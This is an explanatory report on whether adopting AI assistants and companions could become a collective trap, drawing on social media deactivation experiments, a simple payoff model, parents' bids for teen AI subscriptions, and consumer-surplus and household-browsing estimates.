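# Collective traps in the adoption of AI assistants and companions

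## What a collective trap is, and how using AI could become one

In a collective trap, each person is better off using a product when others use it, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Economists have measured such traps most carefully in social media, and some now ask whether AI assistants and AI companions could create them too. AI assistants are general chatbots and agents, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for tasks. People use AI companions for friendship, romance or emotional support. Economists usually take rising use of a product as a sign that it benefits its users, but in a collective trap, use can rise even though everyone would be better off without the product.

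Suppose a student has an essay to write at home and believes that people learn to write by writing. The student would gladly vote to keep AI out of the assignment if the rule bound the whole class, but there is no such rule. Classmates draft with a chatbot, and the instructor reads all the essays in one sitting, so an unaided essay that would have looked good two years ago now looks a little rough beside the others. The student therefore drafts with a chatbot too. This choice is sensible, but it may still leave the student worse off than if nobody in the class had the tool.

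Students at Dartmouth College have described something close to this. Jeff Sharlet, who teaches writing there, asked students for anonymous thoughts on AI. Landymore reports in *College Students Consumed by “Resignation and Despair”* that many hated the tools and did not want to use them, but felt that it was now "submit or fail". Sharlet is a critic of AI and heard only from his own students, but a larger survey supports parts of the picture. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates. Ninety-two percent agreed that using AI harms writing skills, a majority thought that AI cheating was making graded take-home work less fair, and many felt pressure to use AI on such work to keep up. Students also saw value in AI for answering conceptual questions and making practice quizzes. If there is a trap here, it belongs to a particular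 use of AI, drafting graded essays, and a student caught in it could still use AI freely for practice quizzes.

The peer share, s, is the fraction of a person's peers who use AI. The non-user cost is the loss a person suffers by abstaining while others use the product. In the essay case, it is the lower grade an unaided essay earns once the other essays have improved. A positional gain, such as a better place on a grading curve, comes from being ahead of others and vanishes when they catch up. An absolute gain, such as a free evening, remains when everyone has it. Losses can be absolute too. A student who never learns to build an argument still lacks that skill even if classmates lack it as well. A rat race is a collective trap driven by competition for rank, in which each person's effort mostly cancels the others'.

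This thinking about rank draws heavily on the economist Robert Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) and a 2005 article on what Frank called positional externalities. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. When people care where they stand relative to others, one person's rise in rank lowers everyone else's, and the person rising has no reason to take that harm into account. Frank asked readers to choose between a large house among still larger ones and a smaller house that is the biggest around. Many people choose the smaller house. When the choice is about holidays, they tend to choose the longer holiday even if everybody else gets more. Frank argued that people therefore put too much effort into the things that others compare and too little into the rest. Students whose essays are graded on a curve probably put too much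 effort into the grade and too little into learning to write, for the same reason.

### The social media benchmark

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for a trap by asking American college students to value the same app in two ways. How much money would a student demand to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else stayed? And how much would the student pay, or demand, for all participating students at the university to leave together? (The least a person would take as payment for giving something up is that person's willingness to accept. The most a person would give up to obtain something is willingness to pay.)

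On average, TikTok users demanded $55 to leave the app while others stayed, and Instagram users demanded $47. TikTok users would have paid $24 to have everyone leave, themselves included, and Instagram users would have paid $6. So the average user placed substantial value on having the app while others used it, but would have preferred that it not exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tied students' answers to money, using a procedure described in the working version of their article. A computer would draw a random offer, and a student who had agreed to quit for less would receive that offer in return for quitting. Under this rule, nobody gains by exaggerating. For the joint shutdown, the researchers told students that they would pick one student at random to decide for everyone and pay each of the others the amount they needed to leave. A student who chose the shutdown would therefore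 know that classmates would be compensated.

The two valuations differ because they compare use with different alternatives. Economists usually measure consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it, by comparing use with non-use while everybody else carries on as before. Bursztyn and colleagues compared use with a world in which the product does not exist. If a person's well-being in that world is set at zero, the two measures differ by exactly the well-being of a non-user surrounded by users. When that is negative, the usual measure counts relief from a loss as a benefit of the product. A person is in a trap when the usual measure is positive and the other is negative, which can happen only if non-users lose something. On the averages above, the gap over four weeks is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, which is a rough estimate of what a student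 loses by being the only one who leaves.

*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reported that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would pay to have it shut down on their campus. Among users who wished a platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment on map apps, to check whether students simply disliked big technology companies or phones. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, and on average respondents valued the apps' existence at well above zero.

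The benchmark has weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part in a study about deactivating their accounts, and people who refuse such a study probably like the app more. The Instagram average of $6 is small enough that a different sample might change its sign. The TikTok figure looks more reliable, but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform when asked directly, compared with the 60% who would pay for a four-week shutdown on campus. However, students doubted that the joint shutdown would go ahead or be complete, so their answers may understate how much they wanted it.

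Not all users were in the trap. About 40% of TikTok users did not want to pay for a shutdown, so "all would be better off" is an idealization even in the best-documented case. The experiment showed that many users were in a trap and that users in this sample were worse off on average.

A collective trap also differs from addiction. An addict may want to quit regardless of what other people do, and would escape with better self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the kind of trap they describe can hold perfectly rational people with perfect self-control. The student with the essay could easily put the chatbot away, but the grade might suffer.

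### A small model of AI use

The model below is this report's own illustration, and it uses invented numbers, not data from real classrooms. It helps distinguish situations that can look identical from outside.

Let b be the lasting benefit of using AI minus its lasting cost. For the essay, b might combine the hours saved with the writing skill not acquired, and it can be positive or negative. Let p be the early user's lead, the positional gain from using AI when nobody else does. Let q be the non-user cost at its largest, when everybody else uses AI. With peer share s, each person receives:

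- as a user, b + p(1 − s)
- as a non-user, −qs

The lead shrinks as others catch up and is gone when s reaches 1. The abstainer's loss grows as others adopt. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain from using:

b + p + (q − p)s

If everyone uses AI, each person ends with b, and if nobody does, each ends with 0. Universal use is therefore better than universal abstention if b is positive, and worse if b is negative. But each person decides based on their own gain from using AI, which also depends on p and q. A trap can arise when that gain and b have opposite signs.

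| Payoff to each person | Strong lead: b = −3, p = 4, q = 6 | Weak lead: b = −3, p = 2, q = 6 | Lasting benefit: b = +2, p = 2, q = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lone user among abstainers | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| A lone abstainer among users | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Everyone uses AI | −3 | −3 | +2 |

With the strong lead, the gain from using AI is 1 + 2s, which is positive at every peer share, so each student does better by using it whatever the classmates do. Everyone therefore uses it and ends at −3, although all could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player has one choice that is best regardless of what the others choose, but all are worse off when everyone makes it. The class needs an enforced rule, because promises do not help much. Even if every student sincerely promises not to use AI, the first to break the promise moves from 0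 to +1, and each further defection makes the next one more attractive.

With the weak lead, the gain from using AI is −1 + 4s, which is negative when s is below 25% and positive when it is above. This gives two stable outcomes. If nobody in a class uses AI, a student who starts would go from 0 to −1, so nobody starts. If everybody uses it, a student who stops would go from −3 to −6, so nobody stops. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. People want to do what the others are doing, and the group can settle on the worse of the two outcomes.

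Universal use leaves each person at −3 in both settings, but the settings differ in how people can escape. A class with a weak lead can escape if enough students stop using AI together, and no one has to enforce the change afterwards because abstaining is then the better private choice. If only half the class stops, s is 50%, a user gets −2 and an abstainer −3, and the abstainers gradually go back to using AI. If four in five stop, a user gets −1.4 and an abstainer −1.2, so the remaining users have a reason to stop too.

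Whenever b is negative, we can tell these situations apart by comparing the non-user cost, q, and the early lead, p, with the lasting loss (here, 3). Universal use sustains itself if q is larger than the lasting loss. If p is larger than the lasting loss, universal abstention collapses without enforcement, even if everyone has agreed to it.

*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of social networks by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. In the model, "instigators" join a harmful network early because they gain status from it. "Resistors", who dislike the network, follow once staying out becomes worse than joining. A few instigators can be enough to start this cascade. In the weak-lead class, the instigators would be the quarter of students with reasons of their own to use AI. The economists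 also found that a tax equal to the harm each user does may not break up an established harmful network, because one person's leaving hardly changes its size. Breaking it up may take a much higher tax or a ban.

Mistaken beliefs can also tip a class into using AI. Suppose a fifth of the weak-lead class drafts with AI, but everyone believes that half of it does. Students would do better to abstain at the true share, but they start using AI because it would be the better choice if half the class used it, and their belief becomes true. Something like this mistake may be common. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reported from Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's national sample that 23% of college students said they drafted essays with AI, while 54% said their peers did. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a student who has seen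 only two peers draft with AI can truthfully say that peers do it. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon also think it is certain that students under-report their own use to some extent, and possible that they overestimate their peers' use.

If b is instead +2 and p and q keep their weak-lead values, the gain from using AI becomes 4 + 4s. It still rises as classmates adopt, by the same amount as before. The lone abstainer still loses 6 and would still be right to complain of pressure to keep up. But when everyone uses AI, each student ends at +2, which is better than in a class without it. Something like this must have happened with email in offices, where holding out put people at a disadvantage and hardly anyone would want the old system back.

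So peer pressure alone does not prove a trap. The effect of the peer share on the gain from using AI is q − p, which does not include b. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that parents would pay more for a teenager's AI subscription if more other teenagers used AI. This finding is evidence about q − p. Learning about b takes other evidence, such as what people know after using AI, or whether they would choose a world without it.

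The absence of a visible peer effect also proves little. With b = −1, p = 4 and q = 2, the gain from using AI is 3 − 2s, which falls as others adopt but never drops below 1, so everyone still ends up using AI at a loss. In a pure contest for rank, abstainers lose whatever users win, so p equals q and the gain from using AI doesn't depend on the share of peers who use it. That would be a rat race in the strictest sense, and a researcher who looked only for demand that rises with peer use would miss it.

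Among other simplifications, the model treats everyone as identical and b as fixed. In a real class, b may be positive for a weak writer with a job and negative for a future novelist. It may also change over time, because a product can become more useful as more people use it (a network effect), and the lasting harm from not learning to write may depend on what writing is worth in a few years.

### Three views of AI adoption

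People who disagree about AI adoption largely disagree about the sizes of b, p and q. One view is that adoption is a rat race, in which b is negative for many common uses and people take up AI mainly to get ahead or for fear of falling behind. Another is that rising use shows real benefit. On this view b is positive, people would go on using AI if their peers stopped, and holdouts are uncomfortable simply because they are going without something useful. A third view is that AI assistants lack the pull of social networks, because a chatbot works as well for one user as for a million, so people who abstain should lose little. If q is zero, no trap can form even when b is negative, because anyone who is worse off using AI can stop and return to 0.

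Researchers can use evidence from particular settings to decide between these views, and the answer may differ from one setting to another. In schools, it matters whether students would use AI less if their classmates used it less, and whether they learn more or only score higher. For job applications, the question is what an employer can still learn from a well-written letter when every applicant can produce one. At work, much depends on who gets the time that AI saves. With AI companions, q could be large even though people use them alone, if friends who spend their evenings with a companion are no longer available to people who would prefer human company.

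The answers also affect how to interpret people's choices. A system that inferred what people want from what they do would count the student with the essay as a satisfied user. Where a trap exists, schools and employers would need to know which kind it is, because an agreement that would hold on its own in the weak-lead class would fail in the strong-lead one.

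## The view that AI adoption is a rat race

Much of the evidence that people adopt AI to keep up with others comes from parents. Leonardo Bursztyn, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth, three of the economists who measured the social media trap, studied with Alex Imas and Aaron Leonard what parents would pay for a teenager's AI subscription, and why. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026), they argue that fear of falling behind can spread a technology even when many of its adopters would prefer a ban for everyone.

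An earlier version of the paper was titled *Steroids for the Mind?*, and doping is a useful comparison. An athlete who believes steroids are harmful may take them because rivals do, and may still vote for drug tests. Similarly, a parent may suspect that a chatbot will weaken their child's maths skills, pay for it because other children have it, and still wish no student had it.

### Short-run rank and long-run skill

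In the formal model, which Bursztyn and colleagues give in a supplement, each parent decides whether a child uses AI (x = 1) or not (x = 0). The parent's well-being is

u(x, X) + β · w(h − δx, H − δX)

Here u is the value of the child's current standing at school, which depends on the child's own use of AI and on X, the use of AI by students as a whole. The other term, w, is the value of the child's skills later in life, and β is the weight the parent gives it. Without AI, the child would have skill h and students as a whole would have skill H. Each user of AI loses δ of skill.

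The economists assume that using AI helps a child's standing whatever other students do. They also assume that other students' use hurts a child who abstains more than it hurts a child who uses AI. In the classroom model, this second assumption is that q is larger than p, and it makes parents' demand rise with the share of peers who use AI.

By their definition, a parent is in a rat race if they would buy AI at its market price but would prefer that it did not exist. Suppose a parent values the child's long-run loss of skill at $100 and the subscription costs $20. The parent will buy if the short-run gain from using AI, compared with abstaining while others use it, is more than $120. Part of that gain is only relief from falling behind, which is the non-user cost. Suppose that cost is $60, and the child also loses $10 from growing up among less skilled people. Then a parent whose short-run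 gain is between $120 and $190 will buy AI and wish it did not exist. A parent whose gain is above $190 will buy it and be glad it exists.

The $70 gap between those limits is the harm that other people's use does to the child. Without that harm, the limits would be equal and no parent could be in a rat race. Likewise, a social media trap can exist only if people who abstain lose something.

### The bidding experiments

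The economists recruited parents of 13- to 18-year-olds through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. In spring 2025 they ran a main experiment with 993 American parents and a nearly identical one with 999 parents, some of them in Britain and Canada.

Parents first guessed how access to GPT had changed students' scores on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without AI. They earned a dollar if their guess was within two percentage points of a real study's result. In the main experiment, all parents then read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. Roughly half, chosen at random, also read that high school students with access to GPT had scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. That figure came from a field experiment in Turkey.

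Each parent then stated the largest cash bonus they would give up for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. They made four bids, supposing in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 would receive a real outcome, based on their bid for the percentage closest to the true one. A computer would draw a random cash bonus, and the parent would get the subscription if their bid was higher than the bonus and the cash otherwise.

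As in the social media experiment, parents do best by bidding exactly what the subscription is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $25 to a parent. If the parent bids $40 and the computer draws $30, the parent gets the subscription but would have been better off with the $30. If the parent bids $10 and the computer draws $15, the parent gets $15 instead of a subscription worth $25.

Bids rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer share. As peer share went from 20% to 80%, the average bid rose from roughly $17 to roughly $28, an increase of more than 60%. The risk information lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on students' skills by 0.43 standard deviations, and parents who had expected a benefit now, on average, expected harm. But it lowered the average bid by only 36 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83.

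The economists then asked whether parents would prefer a world in which no student could use AI and students learned as they did before. Of the parents who had read the risk information, 57% said yes, compared with 44% of the others. Of all 993 parents, 458 both said yes and had a child who used AI.

The case for a rat race rests on the combination of results. A parent who fears that a child will be left behind might well pay more for AI as it spreads and still want it gone. Few parents would want it gone if they simply thought it was good for their children, and they would have no reason to pay more for it as it spread if they simply thought it was bad.

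### Social learning as a rival explanation

Bids might also rise with the peer share because parents take other people's choices as a guide to quality, which economists call social learning. If most teenagers use AI, parents may conclude that it is useful.

Bursztyn and colleagues reasoned that social learning should also make parents less supportive of a ban as use spreads. They gave 200 parents the risk information, then asked half to imagine that 80% of teenagers used AI and the other half to imagine that 20% did. Support for a ban was 2 percentage points higher in the 80% group, rather than lower. However, the confidence interval ran from 11 points lower to 16 points higher, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

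A larger experiment, with 674 American parents, used real figures. The economists told each parent that either about 80% or about 40% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Parents given the higher figure did not rate Claude Pro, the subscription in the main experiment, significantly better (the difference was 0.18 on a ten-point scale). Their support for a ban did not differ significantly either.

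The same experiment tested whether parents buy AI because its spread makes them think AI skills will matter more for a career. Parents who saw the higher figure did not rate AI literacy as significantly more important. They rated critical thinking as more important, so they apparently still cared about the skills AI might erode.

These tests are evidence against a large role for social learning, but they do not rule it out, contrary to what the economists write. The higher figure raised parents' own estimates of teenage use by only 15 points. In the main experiment, a 15-point difference in peer use was worth less than $3, and a change in perceived quality just big enough to explain $3 might not show up on a ten-point scale. The tests also did not measure bids.

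When asked directly, a majority of the 200 parents thought that a child who did not use AI would be at a disadvantage, and a majority said they would not let their own child use it if no other child in the class did. The economists compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the second answer fits the weak-lead class of traps better, in which nobody wants to go first. The bids are some evidence against the weak-lead reading, since parents still offered about $17 when only a fifth of teenagers used AI. It is unclear which kind of trap this is, or whether it is one at all.

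### Would information reduce adoption?

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that information alone cannot solve the problem, because each parent's best choice depends on what other parents do. *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, an account from Chicago Booth, Imas's business school, draws the practical lesson that campaigns about the risks may not change behaviour. In *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from the German research cluster ECONtribute, Roth similarly said that information about the risks influences parents' assessments but not what they will pay. That is true of the main experiment, but the results of the others are more mixed.

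| Experiment | Effect of peer share on bids | Effect of risk information on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | +$1.83 per 10 points | −$0.36, not significant |
| Near-copy, without the message about benefits | +$1.78 per 10 points | −$4.22 |
| One peer share per parent (186 parents) | $17.98 at 20%, $26.02 at 80% | Not tested |
| One peer share per parent, with or without risk information (410 parents) | Positive | Close to zero |
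| Stronger risk information | Positive | Negative |

In the near-copy, where nobody read that AI improves writing and language performance, the risk information cut the average bid by almost a fifth. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that it cut bids by about $2 when 20% of teenagers used AI and by about $6 when 80% did. The information therefore had the most effect where pressure was greatest, which is not what one would expect if competition led people to disregard it.

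The economists suggest that parents worry less about falling behind when nobody has just reminded them of the short-run benefits. This is plausible, and parents usually hear plenty about the benefits of AI, so the main experiment may be closer to real life. But the economists also tested a stronger warning, which added a summary of a policy report on the risks of AI in education. This gave parents more than a single study to go on for the risks, but not for the benefits. Bids fell, though they were still higher when the peer share was higher.

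Another concern is that parents who fill in four boxes side by side may guess what the researchers hope to see. In the experiments where each parent saw only one peer share, the gap between 20% and 80% was still substantial, at about $8 compared with $11 in the main experiment.

Information reduced demand in two of the experiments, so the claim that it does not is wrong if taken literally. The narrower claim that information does not remove the pressure from peers holds up better. Even in the near-copy, informed parents bid more when 80% of teenagers used AI (about $22) than uninformed parents did when 20% used it (about $16).

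A public campaign may also have a larger effect than the experiments suggest, because parents bid while the peer share stayed fixed. If a campaign led every parent to cut back a little, the peer share would fall, and the economists' estimates imply that this would lower demand further. It is hard to say how much further, since nobody followed the families to see whether a lower bid meant less use.

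The flat bids in the main experiment are not strong evidence for the model. A parent who learns that AI does more lasting damage may still buy it, but should ordinarily value it less. In the formal model, however, skill is worth more among skilled people, so if AI erodes everyone's skill, a child gives up less by losing some too. The economists note that the two effects can cancel out. But because the model allows bids to fall, rise or stay the same, flat bids do little to support it. Its prediction about bans is firmer, since worse news about skills should always raise support for a ban, and support did rise.

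### How many parents want AI gone

The rat race view is right only if people would be better off if nobody used AI, and the evidence for that is thinner. Without the risk information, only 44% of parents preferred a world without student AI use. A majority did after reading one discouraging result about AI without guardrails. A parent who bids more as AI spreads but is glad AI exists is under pressure, but not in a trap.

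The ban question also involved no money. Students in the social media experiment put a price on a joint shutdown, but these parents only said yes or no. We therefore cannot tell how strongly they felt, or whether the losses of those who dislike AI outweigh the gains of those who like it. Their answers could overstate or understate support for a ban. Fewer TikTok users, for example, said they would prefer a world without the platform than were willing to pay for a shutdown. The parents may also have been trying to please the economists, but there is some evidence against this: support for a ban barely changed when the economists varied the peer share, although bids changed a lot.

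Parents' explanations are limited evidence of a rat race. The economists asked the 458 parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI. A research assistant coded about 20% of the answers as social pressure, the most common reason, and the economists consider this a lower bound. But the category was broad enough to include a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use AI because it is so common, which could simply be a view about useful skills. About another quarter of the parents allowed AI only in limited ways or outside schoolwork, which does not contradict wanting a ban.

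Parents' support for a ban depends on the AI tool. In a further experiment with 202 parents, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about Photomath, an app that solves maths problems, and Khanmigo, a tutor that guides students through them. Bids rose with the peer share by similar amounts for both, but 56% of parents supported a ban on maths solvers and only 39% supported one on the structured tutor. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in Tennessee middle schools, offers some support for this distinction, as it found modest maths gains from lessons that included Khanmigo.

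Other surveys suggest that many parents want schools to manage AI rather than remove it. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% of parents of middle and high school students wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes. A parent could want these materials and still prefer a world without AI, but the result does not suggest that a majority wants a ban.

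### What the bids leave open

Parents bid for a premium plan, and most of the families already had a free one. A parent who thinks the free plan causes most of the harm may see little extra harm in the premium plan, and so have no reason to bid less after reading about the risks. The ban question covered all AI, and this difference may explain some of the apparent conflict between what parents bid and what they wanted.

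Bursztyn and colleagues reply that the premium plan allows much more use than the free one, and that a real product with a real price forces parents to make a meaningful trade-off. These points are fair, but the average bid was less than half of the $60 price even when 80% of teenagers used AI. By the economists' own definition, a parent who would not pay the market price is not in a rat race over the premium plan. A trap is more likely with the free plan, since it costs nothing and nearly all the teenagers used some AI tool, but the experiments did not measure how much parents valued that plan.

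Only 49.9% of parents passed the comprehension check, which asked whether a higher bid raised their chance of getting the subscription. The economists excluded the rest, as they had planned, because bids from people who misunderstand the rules mean little. The results therefore describe about half of the parents who tried to take part, and it is hard to guess how the other half would respond to peers.

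The peers were also teenagers from across Texas. A student on the other side of the state cannot lower a Houston student's grade on a curve, though the two may compete for the same university places. Parents might respond more strongly if the peers were their child's classmates, or they might have been reacting to a general sense that the world is changing.

Not all parents give in reluctantly, either. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same*, reported on nationally representative surveys of about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers. AI use rose fast between 2025 and 2026, and higher-income parents used it more and encouraged their teenagers more. These parents may believe in AI's benefits, want their children to stay ahead, or both. If the gains come mostly from getting ahead of others, the harm to non-users will fall more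 heavily on poorer families.

Some evidence suggests that users feel similar pressure. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, surveyed 396 users of generative AI in China and found more problematic use among people more inclined to compare themselves with others, a link partly explained by fear of missing out. This is a correlation, though, and heavy use may also lead people to compare themselves more.

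### Firms that race to invest

Bursztyn and colleagues think firms may be in a similar position. A firm whose rivals are investing in AI may make an unprofitable investment for fear of falling behind, and if enough firms do this, they could create a bubble. BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), a brief from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, gives data centres as an example. Suppose a firm expects to lose $2 billion on a data centre, but would lose $5 billion in business if its rivals built one and it did not. It will build, and if every firm reasons the same way, each loses $2 billion that it would have kept if none had built.

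The economists extend their argument to firms, though none of their experiments involved firms. The logic is sound, but a rat race among firms need not be bad for everyone else. If firms build too many data centres, their customers may get cheaper computing, whereas it is hard to see who gains when a whole class learns less maths. Firms also see losses in their accounts, usually well before a parent could notice that a child had missed a skill, and investors can stop funding them.

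## The view that rising use shows real benefit

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so what parents would pay for a premium plan is a poor guide to what users would lose by going without AI altogether. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure that loss, and estimated that by March 2026 AI tools were worth $172 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid. This estimate is probably the best evidence for the view that people take up AI because it makes their lives better.

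Use has risen fast. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used AI chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and a quarter used them daily, as Novak (2026) reported in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. This weekly figure is oddly higher than Pew's figure for any chatbot use. Differences in samples and wording probably explain more of the gap than the three months between the surveys, but both surveys show a clear rise.

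Much of this use does not seem competitive. About four in ten adults told Pew that they used chatbots to search for information, which was among the most common uses. Such searches can give users an absolute gain with little or no harm to non-users. If a chatbot helps someone work out why the dishwasher is leaking, the neighbours are no worse off, and the repair is just as useful if they all do the same.

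People who do not use chatbots also seem fairly relaxed about not using them. Of the 51% of adults who abstain, 60% cite lack of interest, according to The Next Web (2026). However, the people who would lose most by abstaining have presumably already started using AI, so non-users' lack of interest is weak evidence of what current users would lose without it.

### Putting a value on a free product

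Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, counts goods and services at the price people pay for them. Suppose someone who used to buy a $40 tax guide every year now asks a free chatbot and gets equally good answers. GDP falls by $40, even though the person is $40 better off.

Company revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. In slides for a talk, Collis concluded that about 93% of the gains had gone to consumers.

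The economists estimated the value of something free by asking people how much money they would accept to go without it. They recruited 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and another 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum that a computer picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

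A single answer reveals little about the person who gives it. Someone who turns down $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But because chance decides who gets which offer, the seven groups are alike on average, and the share of people who refuse $20 is an estimate of the share of all users who value a month of AI at more than $20. The seven shares give seven points on a demand curve, and the economists fitted a smooth curve through them. In its simplest form, the share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars is

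1 / (1 + (p/m)^k)

Here m is the median value, the offer that half of users would refuse, and k sets how quickly refusals fall as offers rise. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals against offers. If 30% of users would refuse $100 and about as many would refuse $101, the dollar in between adds 30 cents to the mean. The economists added these amounts from zero to $500, then multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months.

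| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of a month of AI | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value | $2.27 or $3.39 | about $11 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two figures for the 2025 median in different places, but by either one the median rose at least threefold in eight months.

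The growth in the total is less certain than it appears in the table. The user counts rely on a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and both counts are a few months out of date. This matters more for 2025, when use was rising quickly. The July 2025 count uses the February adoption rate of 48%, but the rate had reached 52% by May and 55% by August. With those rates, the 2025 surplus would have been between $126 billion and $133 billion.

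The economists have since repeated the survey. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimates, puts the surplus in July 2026 at $183 billion, 58% above the estimate for a year earlier. All the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

### A few users with very high values

Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less, but the mean amount they would accept is more than ten times higher. For example, suppose ten users, chosen to roughly match the fitted curve, value a month of AI at $0, $0, $1, $3, $7, $16, $50, $170, $500 and $500. The median is $11.50, but the mean is about $125 because the two highest values make up 80% of the total.

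Those two might really want $5,000, but the economists counted no value above $500, their highest offer. They call this conservative, because 12% of respondents refused even $500. The mean depends heavily on this cap. The published mean and median imply that k is about 0.41. With that curve, a cap of $200 would give a mean of about $65, and a cap of $1,000 would give about $200. With no cap, the mean would be infinite, because refusals fall so slowly as offers rise. The median would stay at about $11 whatever the cap.

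The curve also seems to overestimate how many users would refuse large offers. It implies that roughly 17% would refuse $500, but only 12% did. And nobody in the survey gave up AI or received any money, so respondents lost nothing by turning down $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the changes between surveys more reliable than the levels. That seems right, so it is much safer to conclude that users value AI more than they did in 2025 than that it is worth $172 billion.

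The people who valued AI most were mainly those who used it most. Regular users placed a median value on it that was $36.90 higher than infrequent users did, after the economists accounted for other differences. People who used AI for technical help, practical guidance or finding information also valued it more, but using it for writing made no significant difference. This mildly supports the real-benefit view, because writing is where students and job applicants most obviously compete.

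### What households do with the time

If AI saves people time, they should have more time for other things. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, looked for evidence of this in browsing records from American home computers between 2021 and 2024. They sorted websites into productive (such as education, job search and shopping) and leisure (such as games and streaming).

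Comparing households that used ChatGPT with households that did not could mislead. Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the job loss would be the cause of both. The economists therefore used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful a chatbot would be to it. A household scored high if it spent much of its time on sites such as Wikipedia or Quizlet, where a chatbot can do most of what people come for. Among households of similar age and income in the same area, those with higher scores were more likely to start using ChatGPT. When their browsing later changed differently from that of lower-scoring households, the economists attributed the difference to ChatGPT.

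Blank and colleagues estimated that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 between 2022 and 2024 but did not change time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself. The share of browsing spent on search and news fell, while the share spent on games rose. Households did not seem to use ChatGPT mainly for fun, since about 80% of their browsing in the half hours around its use was on productive sites. They concluded that ChatGPT made productive online tasks at home between 76% and 176% more efficient.

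The economists inferred a gain in efficiency even though productive time did not fall. They reasoned that households usually spend more time on productive sites when they spend more time online overall, a pattern they measured using spells of rain. After households adopted ChatGPT, their total browsing rose but their productive browsing did not. In their model, the economists attributed this shortfall to tasks taking less time. But they could not see how much people got done, and households that had lost interest in productive tasks might have left similar browsing records.

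The estimates are also imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1-fold to 18-fold for the increase in leisure browsing. The records leave out phones and everything people do offline, so some of the extra leisure browsing may have replaced watching television. Several of the sites with high scores were for schoolwork, and a household whose children were studying online in 2021 might have played more games by 2024 even without ChatGPT. The economists controlled for the kinds of sites each household had visited and found no sign of diverging trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this explanation less likely.

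Extra leisure benefits people regardless of how much others have, so the study is useful evidence against the idea that AI's benefits are mostly positional. But people visited several coursework platforms unusually often around the times they used ChatGPT, so some of the time saved was probably homework time. For a student, the value of finishing homework sooner depends on what they would have learned by doing it slowly.

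### Giving up AI alone

A more basic problem is that the survey question about giving up AI asks each person to go without it while everyone else keeps it, so the answer includes the non-user cost. In the strong-lead class described earlier, the tool is worth −3 to each student when everyone uses it, but a student who gave it up alone would be at −6, so each would demand 3 to do so. Economists who surveyed the class this way would report a large consumer surplus, although every student would be better off if the tool disappeared.

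The same problem arises when AI is good for everyone. In the class with a lasting benefit, each student would demand 8 to be the only one to give up AI, even though universal use is worth 2. Bursztyn and colleagues had already raised this objection to studies of social media, including earlier work by Brynjolfsson. They also point out that the standard measure instead understates a product's value when non-users gain from other people's use. For example, a patient who never uses a chatbot may benefit from a doctor who uses one well.

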